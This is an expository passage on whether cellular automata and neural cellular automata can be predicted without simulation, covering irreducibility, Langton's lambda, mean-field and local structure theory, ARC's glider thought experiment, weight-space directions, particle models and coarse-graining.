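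Limiting the size of the configurations makes reversibility decidable, but still hard to decide. Bruno Durand proved that deciding whether a two-dimensional rule always sends different bounded configurations to different successors is coNP-complete. Kapytka (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity*, gives a simpler proof that turns any logical formula into a rule and a rectangle of cells. The cells store a trial assignment of truth values, the intermediate results of evaluating the formula, and an extra bit per cell called a label. At each step, the rule checks whether neighbouring entries fit together and can change only the labels. If some assignment makes the formula true, two configurations with different labels have the same successor. If no assignment does, different configurations in the rectangle always have different successors, so the rule is reversible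 there.

Kapytka applied this construction to a formula that falsely states that k + 1 pigeons can be matched one-to-one with k holes. Because the formula is false for every assignment, the rule is reversible on its rectangle, and some cellular automaton runs it backwards. Such an inverse amounts to a proof that the formula is false, since we can check that the inverse undoes the rule. Kapytka showed that a small inverse would give a short proof in a standard logical system, in which every proof of this fact is known to be exponentially long.

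The inverse must therefore have an exponentially large rule table and a neighbourhood that grows with k, although the original rule reads only five cells. This holds whether or not P = NP. So knowing the forward rule, and even knowing that it is reversible, doesn't guarantee a checker a practical local rule for tracing a failure back to its cause.

### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

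Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility in the 1980s for systems whose behaviour we can't determine with much less work than it takes to run them. Rule 90 is reducible, but Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, and his third prize question is about this.

This remains a suspicion because it is very hard to prove that no faster method exists. The threshold is also a choice. Wolfram asks about effort below n, but notes that he could equally have asked about any power of n below n². His broader Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that even very simple systems will be universal if their behaviour looks complex. He writes in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that this principle is "not the kind of thing one can abstractly prove" and has to be tested case by case. The universality of Rule 110 supports the principle,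 but universality is a different property from irreducibility.

Even under a universal rule, some configurations are easy to predict. After 4,000 steps on an otherwise empty grid, a glider in Life is 1,000 cells down and 1,000 cells to the right of where it started. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, stores the futures it has calculated for blocks of cells and reuses them when the same blocks occur again. It can jump ahead by enormous numbers of steps on very regular patterns, but it saves much less computation on disordered ones.

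The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the parts' rules and the external conditions, including the starting state, even though the parts completely determine the whole.

For example, the R-pentomino, a pattern in Life, has five live cells, as a glider does, but takes 1,103 steps to settle into stable objects, small oscillators and departing gliders. People learned this by running it, and we can't see the number by looking at the rule table. Once the run is done, we can predict the pattern's future indefinitely, because we know how each remaining object behaves.

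The words "only by simulation" make the definition difficult to apply. To show that a property is weakly emergent, we would have to prove that no shortcut exists, and nobody has done that for Rule 30's centre column. A less strict version would classify properties by how much simulation they need with the best known method, but the classification could then change whenever someone found a better method.

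Irreducibility also concerns exact predictions. Researchers have found simpler rules that correctly describe blocks of cells, even for some automata where there seems to be no shortcut to predicting individual cells.

### Applying the theorems to one trained rule

These results describe worst cases, which is the main objection to using them against NCAs. Nilpotency is undecidable because some rules encode difficult tiling problems, and a designer who trains a rule to grow a lizard has no reason to produce such a rule. Training may even favour predictable rules. For example, the persist models of Zuo and colleagues held their pictures for 4,096 steps.

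Kari's theorems don't apply to the standard NCA design by itself. It has 8,336 parameters, so if each has 32 bits, there are at most 2²⁶⁶⁷⁵² such rules. For any yes-or-no question about a finite set of rules, a correct table of answers exists, even if nobody could ever compile it, and a program that looks up answers in that table counts as an algorithm. The theorems apply to NCAs only if we allow networks and cell states of every size, since such networks can reproduce every finite rule table. The theorems also assume deterministic updates, while the standard design uses a random mask.

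For the same reason, "Is this rule nilpotent?" can't be undecidable when it refers to one particular rule. The answer is yes or no, and we may be able to prove which. The theorem excludes a checker that returns the correct answer for every rule. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be correct the rest of the time, like the reachability analysis of Kresse and colleagues.

A question about a single trained rule can be undecidable if it covers infinitely many starting patterns. The learned circuit for Life is an example, because no algorithm can tell for every finite pattern on an infinite grid whether a marked cell will ever become live. Showing the same for a lizard rule would require finding configurations in which it carries out arbitrary computations, since a complicated picture or a large network doesn't prove undecidability.

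But the objection doesn't show that a trained rule is easy to predict either. Training rewards good behaviour only from the starting configurations it uses, and Zuo and colleagues' grow models failed even from their usual seed when run for longer. A rule can be stable near its target and still behave in complicated ways elsewhere.

Whether running the automaton is enough to predict the grid depends on which starting configurations we have to cover. For the lizard circuit of Miotti and colleagues, one run can be enough if the grid always starts from the seed. But its 20×20 training grid has 400 cells with 128 bits each, so it has 2⁵¹²⁰⁰ possible starting configurations. To cover all of them, we would need an argument based on the circuit's structure.

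## Predicting behaviour from statistics of the rule or its weights

Coarser properties, such as the long-run share of live cells, may be predictable even when individual cells can be predicted only by running the rule. Several methods try to predict these properties from the rule table or from a trained network's weights.

### Langton's lambda

The computer scientist Chris Langton proposed one of the simplest statistics, λ (lambda). Take a rule with K states per cell and N cells in the neighbourhood. Choose one state as the quiescent state, usually the dead one, and let n be the number of rule-table entries that return it. Then λ is the fraction of entries that return anything else:

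λ = (Kᴺ − n) / Kᴺ

Life has 140 live entries out of 512, so its λ is about 0.273.

In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Langton (1990) generated and ran rules with increasing values of λ. In one series, each rule had four states and a five-cell neighbourhood, and ran on a ring of 128 cells. At λ = 0.40, the ring settled into a fixed or repeating pattern after about 60 steps. This took almost 1,000 steps at 0.45 and about 12,000 at 0.50. Above 0.50, the ring stayed disordered for as long as Langton ran it. It reached this disorder faster as λ rose, and at 0.75 it looked random after a single step.

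Langton concluded that rules capable of computation are most likely to occur near the transition between order and chaos, because computation needs patterns that last and signals that travel. He places Life in this region in a footnote.

But rules with the same λ can behave very differently, as Rule 90 and Rule 30 do with a λ of ½. Langton warned that λ discriminates poorly between rules with so few states and neighbours, and that the transition comes at different values in different series of rules. Larger rule tables don't remove the problem. If every cell keeps its current state, nothing on the grid ever changes, yet with K states λ is 1 − 1/K for any neighbourhood, the value at which Langton found the most disorder. About 10¹²⁹ rule tables with Life's neighbourhood have exactly 140 live entries, the same number as Life.

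The physicist Norman Packard tested the link with computation by using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best rules in a population and recombines and mutates them. The rules had to decide whether a row contained more 1s than 0s, and turn the whole row to 1s or 0s accordingly. Packard's evolved rules clustered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83, near the two transitions for rules of this size. (There are two because swapping 0s and 1s turns λ into 1 − λ.)

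Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times and found that λ values clustered around 0.43 and 0.57. They also argued that good rules for this task should have a λ close to ½. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a rule that returns 0 more often than 1 will push some rows with a majority of 1s towards 0s. A hand-designed rule with a λ of exactly ½ classified about 98% of test rows correctly, compared with about 95% for the best evolved rules.

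The evolved rules missed ½ because they specialised. Some turned most of the row to 0s but expanded any large block of 1s, and others did the reverse. The block size that triggered expansion suited the 149-cell rows used in evolution. On rows of 599 and 999 cells, large blocks were more likely to occur by chance, and the rules made many more mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues could not explain why Packard's results were so different, and they said they had not disproved a link between computation and phase transitions. But their symmetry argument shows that a task can require a λ far from the transition, so λ is a poor guide to whether a rule can perform a given task. λ is not defined for a standard NCA, because it has no finite rule table whose entries can be counted.

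### Treating the cells as independent

A mean-field estimate uses more of the rule table than λ does. Suppose each cell in Life is live with probability p, independently of all the others. A cell can be live at the next step in three ways:

- It is dead and has three live neighbours. There are 56 ways to choose the three, so the probability is 56p³(1 − p)⁶.
- It is live and has two live neighbours. There are 28 ways to choose the two, so the probability is 28p³(1 − p)⁶.
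- It is live and has three live neighbours, with probability 56p⁴(1 − p)⁵.

Adding these gives the density at the next step, in the form that *On patterns and dynamics of Rule 22 cellular automaton* (2020) also uses:

p′ = 84p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p⁴(1 − p)⁵

The coefficients add up to Life's 140 live entries. At p = ½, all 512 neighbourhoods are equally likely and p′ is 140/512, so λ is the value of the mean-field curve at that single point.

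To forecast the long run, we feed each result back into the equation. A starting density of 0.30 becomes 0.343, then 0.368, then 0.370, where it stays. The density also stays the same at 0 and at about 0.19, but 0.19 is unstable. A density slightly above 0.19 climbs to 0.37, and one slightly below 0.19 falls to 0. The mean-field forecast is therefore that a random grid with 30% of its cells live at the start will have 37% live in the long run.

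Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, ran Life from random starts with a live-cell density of 0.3, on grids up to 512 cells wide with opposite edges joined. They estimated a final density of 0.02872 for an infinitely large grid. The mean-field forecast is almost 13 times this estimate.

The estimate for the first step is exactly right on average, because the cells of a random starting grid are independent. After that, the states of neighbouring cells are related because the cells share neighbours. Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state*, confirmed that this causes the error. They kept Life's rule but gave every cell eight randomly chosen neighbours at each step, and the density settled near 37%, as predicted. The same 512-entry rule table can therefore lead to a density of 37% or 3%, depending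 on how the cells are connected.

On the real grid, some regions become empty by chance, and an empty region can refill only from its edges. Reia and Kinouchi estimate that the density along a straight boundary between an empty region and a dense one is about half of 0.37, or 0.185. This is just below the unstable value of 0.19, so the mean-field equation predicts a slight fall, to about 0.179, and the empty regions slowly expand. The explanation is heuristic, but it fits the slow decline that Cornu and Hilhorst observed, which can take thousands of steps.

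The live cells that remain belong mostly to small objects that stay still or repeat every two steps. The most common still object is a two-by-two block, in which each cell has three live neighbours and so survives forever. If the cells were independent at the measured density, a live cell would have only about a 2% chance of surviving the next step.

The starting density matters too, but the mean-field equation puts the threshold too high. It predicts that any random grid with a density below 0.19 will die out. In simulations on a grid 256 cells wide, *Cellular Automata* shows the final density changing at a starting density of around 0.05.

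Mean-field estimates work much better for many other rules. Reia and Kinouchi simulated 3,501 relatives of Life for which mean-field theory predicts a stable non-zero density, and many stayed close to the predicted density. Each simulation started at that density, so the comparison tests whether a grid keeps it more than whether the grid would reach it from a different starting density. In other rules, empty regions took over part or all of the grid. Mean-field theory also does not capture the ability of some learned rules to store information.

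A growing NCA violates the assumptions because it starts from a single seed rather than a random grid. Its target has different colours in different places, so one average density is little help in predicting whether a lizard will appear. The estimate would also have to track a probability distribution over 16 continuous channels instead of a single number p.

### Keeping track of blocks

Local structure theory reduces the mean-field error by tracking the probabilities of blocks of neighbouring cells. According to *Construction of local structure maps for cellular automata* (2013), Howard Gutowitz and colleagues introduced it as a generalisation of mean-field theory.

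The difficulty is that the equations never close. In an elementary cellular automaton, the next state of a three-cell block depends on five cells, the next state of a five-cell block depends on seven, and so on. Local structure theory stops at a chosen length and estimates the probabilities of longer blocks from shorter ones. For example, if we know the probabilities of all three-cell blocks, we can estimate the probability of the four-cell block abcd:

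P(abcd) ≈ P(abc) · P(bcd) / P(bc)

This method, called the Bayesian extension, assumes that once we know b and c, knowing a as well doesn't help us predict d. *Minimal entropy approximation for cellular automata* (2013) explains that this gives the most random distribution compatible with the known probabilities.

Suppose half the cells in a row are live, and live cells tend to cluster, so two neighbouring cells are both live with probability 0.45. A mean-field estimate of the probability that three adjacent cells are all live is 0.5³ = 0.125. An estimate using the pair probability is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.405.

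*Evaluating the Quality of Local Structure Approximation Using Elementary Rule 14* (2020) shows how this works for a whole rule. Four probabilities, P(0), P(00), P(000) and P(010), determine the probabilities of all blocks of up to three cells. The exact equations for Rule 14 also contain P(01000), which these four don't determine. Replacing it with P(010) · P(100) · P(000) / (P(10) · P(00)) gives equations that contain only the original four, which we can iterate like the mean-field equation.

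The method also works for rules that update only a random share of the cells at each step, as in a standard NCA. *Local structure approximation as a predictor of second order phase transitions* (2013) uses it for such rules because direct calculation isn't possible near their phase transitions.

Longer blocks capture more correlations, but the number of possible patterns rises quickly, especially in two dimensions. A three-by-three block of two-state cells has 512 patterns, a four-by-four block has 65,536 and a five-by-five block has about 34 million. Updating the probabilities of three-by-three blocks exactly requires those of the five-by-five blocks around them. Cornu and Hilhorst found that correlations in Life eventually extend over about 50 cells, and a 50-by-50 block has more than 10⁷⁵² patterns.

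Smaller blocks are sometimes enough. *Approximating dynamics of a number-conserving cellular automaton by a finite-dimensional dynamical system* (2026) describes a one-dimensional rule for which three-cell blocks give exactly the right long-run probabilities. The rule conserves the number of 0s and the number of occurrences of 101. The forecast was correct only when the researchers held the probabilities that never change constant in the equations. When they replaced one of these, P(00100), with its Bayesian estimate, the forecast was wrong. Anyone using the approximation therefore has to find out first what the rule conserves.

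Reia and Kinouchi doubt that an earlier extension of mean-field theory from one time step to two is enough for Life. The measured density is an average over empty and dense regions, and no single typical neighbourhood represents both. They note that another model, which scatters Life's common stable objects over the grid and removes any that collide, predicts the final density well. That model requires knowing which objects are common, which people learned by running Life.

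### Finding gliders by heuristic argument

A density forecast gives no information about gliders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, used gliders as a test case for a different kind of forecast. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a thought experiment in which scientists can observe only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is live 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be live and B would be live 100 steps later in about 0.0001% of cases. The scientists see this in 0.01% of cases and suspect that something travels from A to B.

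They train a model that predicts the observations well. Unknown to them, the model contains a simulation of Life that starts with 10% of cells live. The aim is to find the reason for the correlation by analysing the model, then use that reason to recognise gliders automatically.

ARC proposes a heuristic argument, which estimates a probability without proving it. The argument assumes that events are independent until someone finds a reason they are not. It therefore begins with the mean-field calculation, in which the density falls from 10% to about 5% after one step and to less than 1% after two. This calculation gives no correlation between A and B.

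The argument then adds the case where the five live cells of a glider appear in the starting grid, nothing gets in the way, and the glider passes A and then, 100 steps later, B. ARC puts the probability of the starting pattern at about 0.004% per cell, which matches 4 × 0.1⁵, with one term for each of a glider's four shapes. Requiring the other four cells in each three-by-three square to be dead lowers the probability to about 0.0026%.

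The assumption that nothing gets in the glider's way is much less secure. The glider's three-by-three square sweeps over 134 cells on its way from A to B. If the density were close to zero, as in the mean-field estimate, these cells would almost certainly all be empty. But if each were live independently with the measured long-run probability of 0.0287, the chance of that would be only about 2%. Real debris comes in clumps, so clear paths are more common than this, but the error could still be large. ARC acknowledges that its argument underestimates the debris and ignores gliders that form later.

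To decide whether a new observation came from a glider, the scientists check whether the events in the argument happened. If one glider passed A and a different one passed B, those events did not happen, so the observation doesn't count. But the check also rejects a glider from a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders regularly, because the argument depends on the glider being there at the start. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two signals but does not know whether this will work.

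Another problem is that we can split any argument into cases, such as gliders that appear when a certain distant cell is live and gliders that appear when it is dead. If we picked a rare detail of the new example and kept only the case without it, we could always explain the usual correlation without explaining the new example, so every glider would look suspicious. ARC hoped to exclude such arguments but had no finished method.

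The example also leaves out the step of discovering the glider, since it starts with five cells already known to form one. For Life, a computer could find them by running all 512 patterns in a three-by-three square on an otherwise empty grid for four steps and looking for one that reappears somewhere else. This search is very short, but it still requires simulation. A standard NCA has no such list of patterns to try.

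ARC has since tested related ideas on real networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compares ways to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Extrapolating from the models' internal values worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better still.

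### Directions in weight space

For a trained NCA, we can look for patterns in the weights. Hartl and colleagues did this with their roughly 25,000 NCAs, which grow different emoji and share a set of base weights called the scaffold. Each NCA adds its own change to the scaffold through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique for adjusting large language models.

LoRA leaves a matrix of weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

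W = W₀ + AB

A has r columns and B has r rows, where r is the rank. With r = 1, A and B are two lists of numbers, and the weight in row i and column j changes by aᵢbⱼ. The first layer of this NCA has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights, but a rank-one change to it needs 96 + 96 = 192 numbers. The second layer needs another 128. The total of 320 is 2.6% of the network's parameter count of 12,416.

Hartl and colleagues took an NCA that grows a blue fish and trained one rank-one change for its width and another for its height. The training targets were 25 versions of the fish, with widths and heights from 25 to 49 pixels. To multiply the width by w and the height by h, they set the weights to

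W = W_fish + β · log(w) · A₁B₁ + β · log(h) · A₂B₂

where β is a constant. When w and h are both 1, the logarithms are zero and the fish keeps its original size. Doubling and halving the width use the same change with opposite signs.

The formula also worked for sizes between and somewhat beyond those used in training. Although the researchers had trained it only on the blue fish, it also resized a different fish, a lizard and a fire extinguisher, largely keeping their proportions and internal details. Hartl and colleagues expect such transfer only between NCAs with the same scaffold.

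The researchers also looked for directions that they had not trained. They computed AB for all 25,000 NCAs and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. An NCA's position along the first direction had a correlation of −0.71 with the width of its target, and its position along the second had a correlation of −0.73 with the height. Someone could therefore estimate a picture's width or height from the weights without growing the picture, but each direction accounts for only about half of the variation in the corresponding measurement.

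Moving an NCA's weights along these directions stretched or shrank its picture. The researchers found other directions by subtracting the average weights of one group of NCAs from those of another. Moving along the difference between NCAs for one designer's emojis and all the others added that designer's black outline. Another difference, based on emojis made of two similar parts, could split a picture into two.

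These directions are less clean than the trained ones, since the first two also change the picture's brightness and adding the black outline makes the picture smaller. The directions found for width and height have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trained ones, so quite different changes to the weights can have similar visible effects. A few directions were enough to reproduce a picture's rough shape, but fine details often needed thousands.

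The method failed for regeneration. Training a low-rank change on top of an NCA that couldn't repair damage did not make it significantly better at repair. Hartl and colleagues then trained two NCAs from the scaffold to grow the same picture, and damaged only one of them during training. That one repaired itself better, but adding the difference between the two sets of weights to an NCA for another picture gave a largely dysfunctional result. A checker would care more about repair than about width, and the researchers found no direction for repair that carried over to another picture.

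All the successful directions came from observing outcomes. The researchers trained the size changes by growing fish and comparing them with targets, and they labelled the other directions by looking at what the NCAs were supposed to draw. The 320 numbers don't show how the cells together produce a wider fish. To predict a new property this way, such as whether a picture will last 4,096 steps, someone would first have to run many NCAs for that long and record which ones fail.

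## Modelling large-scale patterns instead of single cells

Researchers can use Langton's λ, a mean-field estimate or a direction in weight space to predict some feature of the final grid, but none of these describes how the grid reaches its final state. To describe that process, researchers build models from parts larger than a cell, which can be moving boundaries between regions, blocks of cells, or states of the whole grid.

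### A task that needs the whole row

In density classification, Packard's task for evolving rules, a ring of cells has to settle entirely into the state that was more common at the start. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, allow two steps for each cell in the ring, or 298 steps for 149 cells. An ordinary program could do this by counting the cells in each state, but here each cell reads only itself and the three cells on either side.

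The rule table therefore has 2⁷ = 128 entries. Crutchfield and colleagues tested the obvious rule for the task, in which each cell takes the more common state among the seven it reads, on 10,000 random rows at each of three sizes. It failed every time. Small regions quickly become all 1s or all 0s, but where two such regions meet, both persist.

The researchers then ran a genetic algorithm 300 times. In 280 runs, the best rules were the kind Mitchell and colleagues had described, which expand any large block of one state. In 11 runs, the best rules turned almost every row into the same state. The other nine runs produced better rules. One of these classified 77.5% of random 149-cell rows correctly and 72.8% of 999-cell rows, where the block-expanding rules did no better than guessing.

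These scores are low partly because a row set by coin tosses is split almost evenly between 0s and 1s. An ancestor of the same rule scored 97% on rows whose share of 1s was spread evenly from none to all, but only 73.5% on coin-toss rows. Other researchers have proved that no single two-state rule can classify every row correctly on rings of every size. A checker therefore needs to know which rows a rule gets wrong, and why.

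The successful rule's table is 0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F in hexadecimal. We can expand this into 128 bits and look up what a cell will do in any neighbourhood, but no entry describes a comparison between distant parts of the row, just as no entry in Life's table describes a glider. Crutchfield and colleagues liken reading the table to explaining how a calculator finds square roots by describing the motion of electrons in its chip.

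### Filtering out the domains

To find larger parts, we run the rule and print each row below the previous one. After about ten steps, three kinds of region fill most of the row: all 0s, all 1s, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. Each is a domain, a region with a regular pattern that the rule preserves. Two entries in the table confirm this for the checkerboard. The neighbourhood 0101010 gives 0 and 1010101 gives 1, so every cell inside a checkerboard flips at each step and the region remains a checkerboard.

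A program called a domain filter then reads each row from left to right. It prints white while the cells fit one of the three patterns, and black where the pattern breaks. The filtered picture shows only the boundaries between domains, as thin lines. A boundary that keeps its shape as it moves, or repeats a short cycle of shapes, is called a particle.

Some domains are harder to see. Under Rule 18, an elementary cellular automaton, a cell is live at the next step if it is dead now and exactly one of its two neighbours is live. The result looks random. But if every even-numbered cell is dead, every odd-numbered cell will be dead at the next step, because both its neighbours were dead. The pattern "every second cell is dead" therefore survives, with odd and even places swapped at each step, whatever states the other cells are in.

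Filtering Rule 18 leaves only the places where this alternation slips, such as two adjacent live cells. Crutchfield and colleagues report that on an infinite row these particles wander at random and annihilate in pairs when they meet. That sentence describes the rule's large-scale behaviour, even though single cells are hard to predict.

### A catalogue of particles

The next step is to list the particles and measure their velocities. A particle's velocity is the number of cells it moves in one cycle of its shapes, divided by the number of steps in the cycle. Velocities to the right are positive. For the density rule above, the list has six particles.

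| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0s | 1s | Splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | Checkerboard | −1 |
| μ | Checkerboard | 1s | +1 |
| δ | Checkerboard | 0s | −3 |
| η | 1s | Checkerboard | +3 |

We then list what happens when two particles meet:

| Collision | Result |
|---|---|
| β and γ | η |
| μ and β | δ |
| η and δ | β |
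| η and μ | Both vanish, leaving 1s |
| γ and δ | Both vanish, leaving 0s |

These two tables show how the rule compares regions. Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into 60 0s followed by 89 1s. The boundary between them, α, splits into γ and μ, and a checkerboard grows in the gap. γ moves left through the 0s and after 60 steps reaches β, the boundary at their other end. The collision produces η, which moves right at three cells per step. μ is then 120 cells ahead but moves at only one cell per step, so η catches it after another 60 steps. Both vanish, and at step 120 the whole ring is 1s.

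If the 0s had been in the majority, μ would have reached β first. That collision produces δ, which catches γ and leaves the ring full of 0s. The rule finds the larger region by a race between two particles that start together and move at the same speed.

A real row has many regions, and often neither of two neighbouring regions fully replaces the other. For example, a stretch might have 20 0s followed by 30 1s, with a β at each end. γ reaches the left β after 20 steps, and μ reaches the right one after 30. The resulting η and δ then collide and form a new β, 20 cells to the right of the original α. The stretch now has 40 1s and 10 0s, and it then interacts with regions further away.

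Crutchfield and colleagues used the particles to explain the rule's mistakes. Sometimes the disordered early steps produce regions of the wrong size. In one row with 48% 1s, the regions of 1s covered 65 cells by step 8 and the regions of 0s only 44, so the rule gave the wrong answer. In other rows, the majority's regions correctly cover more cells in total, but they are scattered, and smaller neighbours cut them off one at a time. This happens more often on longer rows, which is why the rule is less accurate on them.

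The catalogue also shows why a rule from another run did worse, scoring 64.1% on 999-cell rows. Its particles close in on a region of 0s half as fast as on a region of 1s. In one example, a block of 64 0s outlasted a block of 85 1s.

We can use ablation to test whether a domain matters, as with a hidden channel. Crutchfield and colleagues flipped the table entries that keep the checkerboard going. In an early ancestor of the successful rule, this made no difference, so the checkerboard was a by-product there. In a later ancestor, accuracy on coin-toss rows fell from 59.5% to 54%.

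The same two particles can produce different results when they collide, depending on where each is in its cycle, so a list of collisions taken from observed runs could miss a rare result. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved a limit on how many different results a pair can produce when the domains are periodic. Once the list contains that many results for a pair, it is complete for that pair.

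### Predicting a rule's accuracy from its particles

If the particles really explain how a rule works, they should be enough to predict how often it succeeds. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested this with a model that contains no cells at all:

- Run the rule on 10,000 random rows, each until only domains and particles are left, and record how often each domain and particle follows another.
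- Use these frequencies to generate artificial rows of domains and particles.
- Calculate from the positions and velocities when the next two particles will meet, replace them with the result in the catalogue, and repeat.
- Count the run as a success if all the particles vanish in time and the right domain is left.

The model treats particles as having no width and collisions as taking no time. It leaves out collisions of three or more particles. When a collision has several possible results, the model selects one at random, using the observed frequencies as probabilities.

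Hordijk and colleagues built such models for five density rules from successive stages of one evolutionary run. They also modelled five rules for synchronisation, a task in which the whole ring must end up alternating between all 0s and all 1s.

| Rule | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Density 1 | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Density 2 | 51.45% | 52.91% |
| Density 3 | 54.87% | 54.05% |
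| Density 4 | 69.23% | 74.47% |
| Density 5 | 77.02% | 76.89% |
| Synchronisation 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Synchronisation 2 | 31.61% | 33.16% |
| Synchronisation 3 | 50.63% | 49.23% |
| Synchronisation 4 | 99.91% | 96.55% |
| Synchronisation 5 | 100.00% | 95.96% |

The largest error, for Density 4, comes from a pattern that lasts a long time before disappearing. The catalogue doesn't include this pattern, so on some rows the model covers only the last stage of the run, which the rule handles well.

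The last synchronisation rule never failed in the tests, yet the model predicts failure in 4% of runs. Part of the reason is that the model doesn't account for the length of the ring, so in some of its runs a zigzag domain takes over the whole ring. This can't happen on a ring of 149 cells, because the zigzag repeats every four cells and 149 is not divisible by four.

An earlier version of the model did much worse on the best density rule. In *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996) placed the particles at random positions, and their model predicted an accuracy of 59.0% for the rule, whose actual accuracy was 77.0%. The rule works by comparing the sizes of regions, and random placement destroys the information about those sizes. The 1998 model keeps more of this information and predicts 76.9%.

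This agreement is good evidence that particles capture how these rules work, but the model is not a more efficient way to measure accuracy. Its frequencies come from the first part of 10,000 runs, and finishing those runs would have given the accuracy directly to within about half a percentage point. The agreement is also only between averages, so the model could succeed on the wrong rows and still give the right percentage.

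### Replacing blocks with single cells

Coarse-graining replaces each block of cells with one cell of a new automaton that follows a simpler rule. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld require that running the original rule and then summarising the blocks give exactly the same result as summarising the blocks first and then running the new rule.

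For an elementary automaton, the procedure starts with a block size N. We run the rule for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells, which is just enough to determine the middle N cells. Let F(x₁, x₂, x₃) be the middle block that results from the three starting blocks. We then choose a projection P, which assigns each block a state of the new automaton, and look for a rule g such that

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

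for every choice of the three blocks. If two sets of blocks have the same projections but lead to different results, no such g exists and we have to try another projection or block size. A projection that gives every block the same state always works, but it doesn't count because it keeps no information.

Rule 146 passes this test even though it is disordered, with runs that look random. A cell is live at the next step if all three cells in its neighbourhood are live, or if only the left or only the right one is. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with P equal to 1 if all three cells in a block are live and 0 otherwise.

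Three adjacent cells can all be live after a step only if the five cells around them were all live before it. If the first of the three became live from the neighbourhood 100, the second must have had 001, and the third neighbourhood then starts with 01, which never gives a live cell. If the first had 001, the second neighbourhood starts with 01, so the second cell can't be live. All three neighbourhoods must therefore have been 111.

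By the same argument, a block of three live cells after three steps requires nine live cells at the start. The new cell is therefore 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This is Rule 128, under which every finite block of 1s shrinks until it disappears, so we can predict its future immediately.

The prediction is correct but leaves out most of what happens. Changing one cell in the starting row of Rule 146 can cause differences that spread without limit, and the coarse version may show none of them. It predicts how long a solid block of live cells will last, but not the disorder around it.

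Other coarse-grainings keep more useful information. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of two cells and recorded only how many cars each contained. The resulting three-state rule correctly tracks empty stretches, free-flowing traffic and jams.

### How many rules can be coarse-grained

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants obtained by swapping left and right or 0 and 1.

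The figure of 240 includes some very uninformative cases. One is Rule 110, which can run any program. The pattern 01010 has no predecessor under Rule 110, so it can occur only in the starting row. If we give this block the state 1 and all other five-cell blocks the state 0, the new automaton is Rule 0, in which every cell is 0 after one step. This predicts only that 01010 will never appear after the starting row.

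A better example is a universal automaton with 14 states that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed. Their design leaves some entries of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that the cell keeps its state. They then found a projection that maps each two-cell block to one of four coarse states, which never changes, whatever computation the grid carries out.

Larger blocks are hard to search because they have so many possible projections. With two states per cell before and after coarse-graining, there are 65,534 projections for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, fill in a projection one block at a time and abandon it as soon as it breaks the condition, much as a SAT solver does. On a laptop, they found every coarse-graining from one elementary rule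 to another for blocks of up to seven cells. Of these, 56 were new, none of which needed seven cells. Many lead only to Rule 0 or its opposite, Rule 255.

Song and Grochow left open whether the 16 exceptions can be coarse-grained at all. The list seems to shrink if the new rules can have more than two states. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) cites a 2015 study by Dzwinel and Magiera in which only Rules 30 and 45 and their variants seemed impossible to coarse-grain.

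Israeli and Goldenfeld expect almost every rule to have a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. For blocks of three cells, the table for F has 512 rows of three bits each, yet the eight bits of the original rule determine all of it. Larger blocks make the table longer without adding information, so it becomes more regular. In experiments with random tables, the more regular ones were more likely to have a coarse-graining, even when the two new states had to cover equal numbers of old ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld have this numerical evidence but no proof.

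### What this means for irreducible rules

In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that an irreducible system can be predictable at a coarser level. Physicists rarely need the position of every atom, so the lack of a shortcut for predicting those positions may not matter to them.

Their examples support a narrower claim. They use "irreducible" to mean undecidable, and Rule 110 and the 14-state automaton are irreducible in this sense because both are universal. Wolfram asked a different question, about how much effort it takes to compute one cell of Rule 30, which is one of the few rules that nobody has found a way to coarse-grain.

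A checker usually wants to predict a particular property, such as whether a picture will survive, but a search for coarse-grainings can end with any projection that works. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that the system determines which projections are valid and that we can choose only among those. For Rule 146, we can choose to follow solid blocks, but we can't assume that a projection exists for whatever else interests us.

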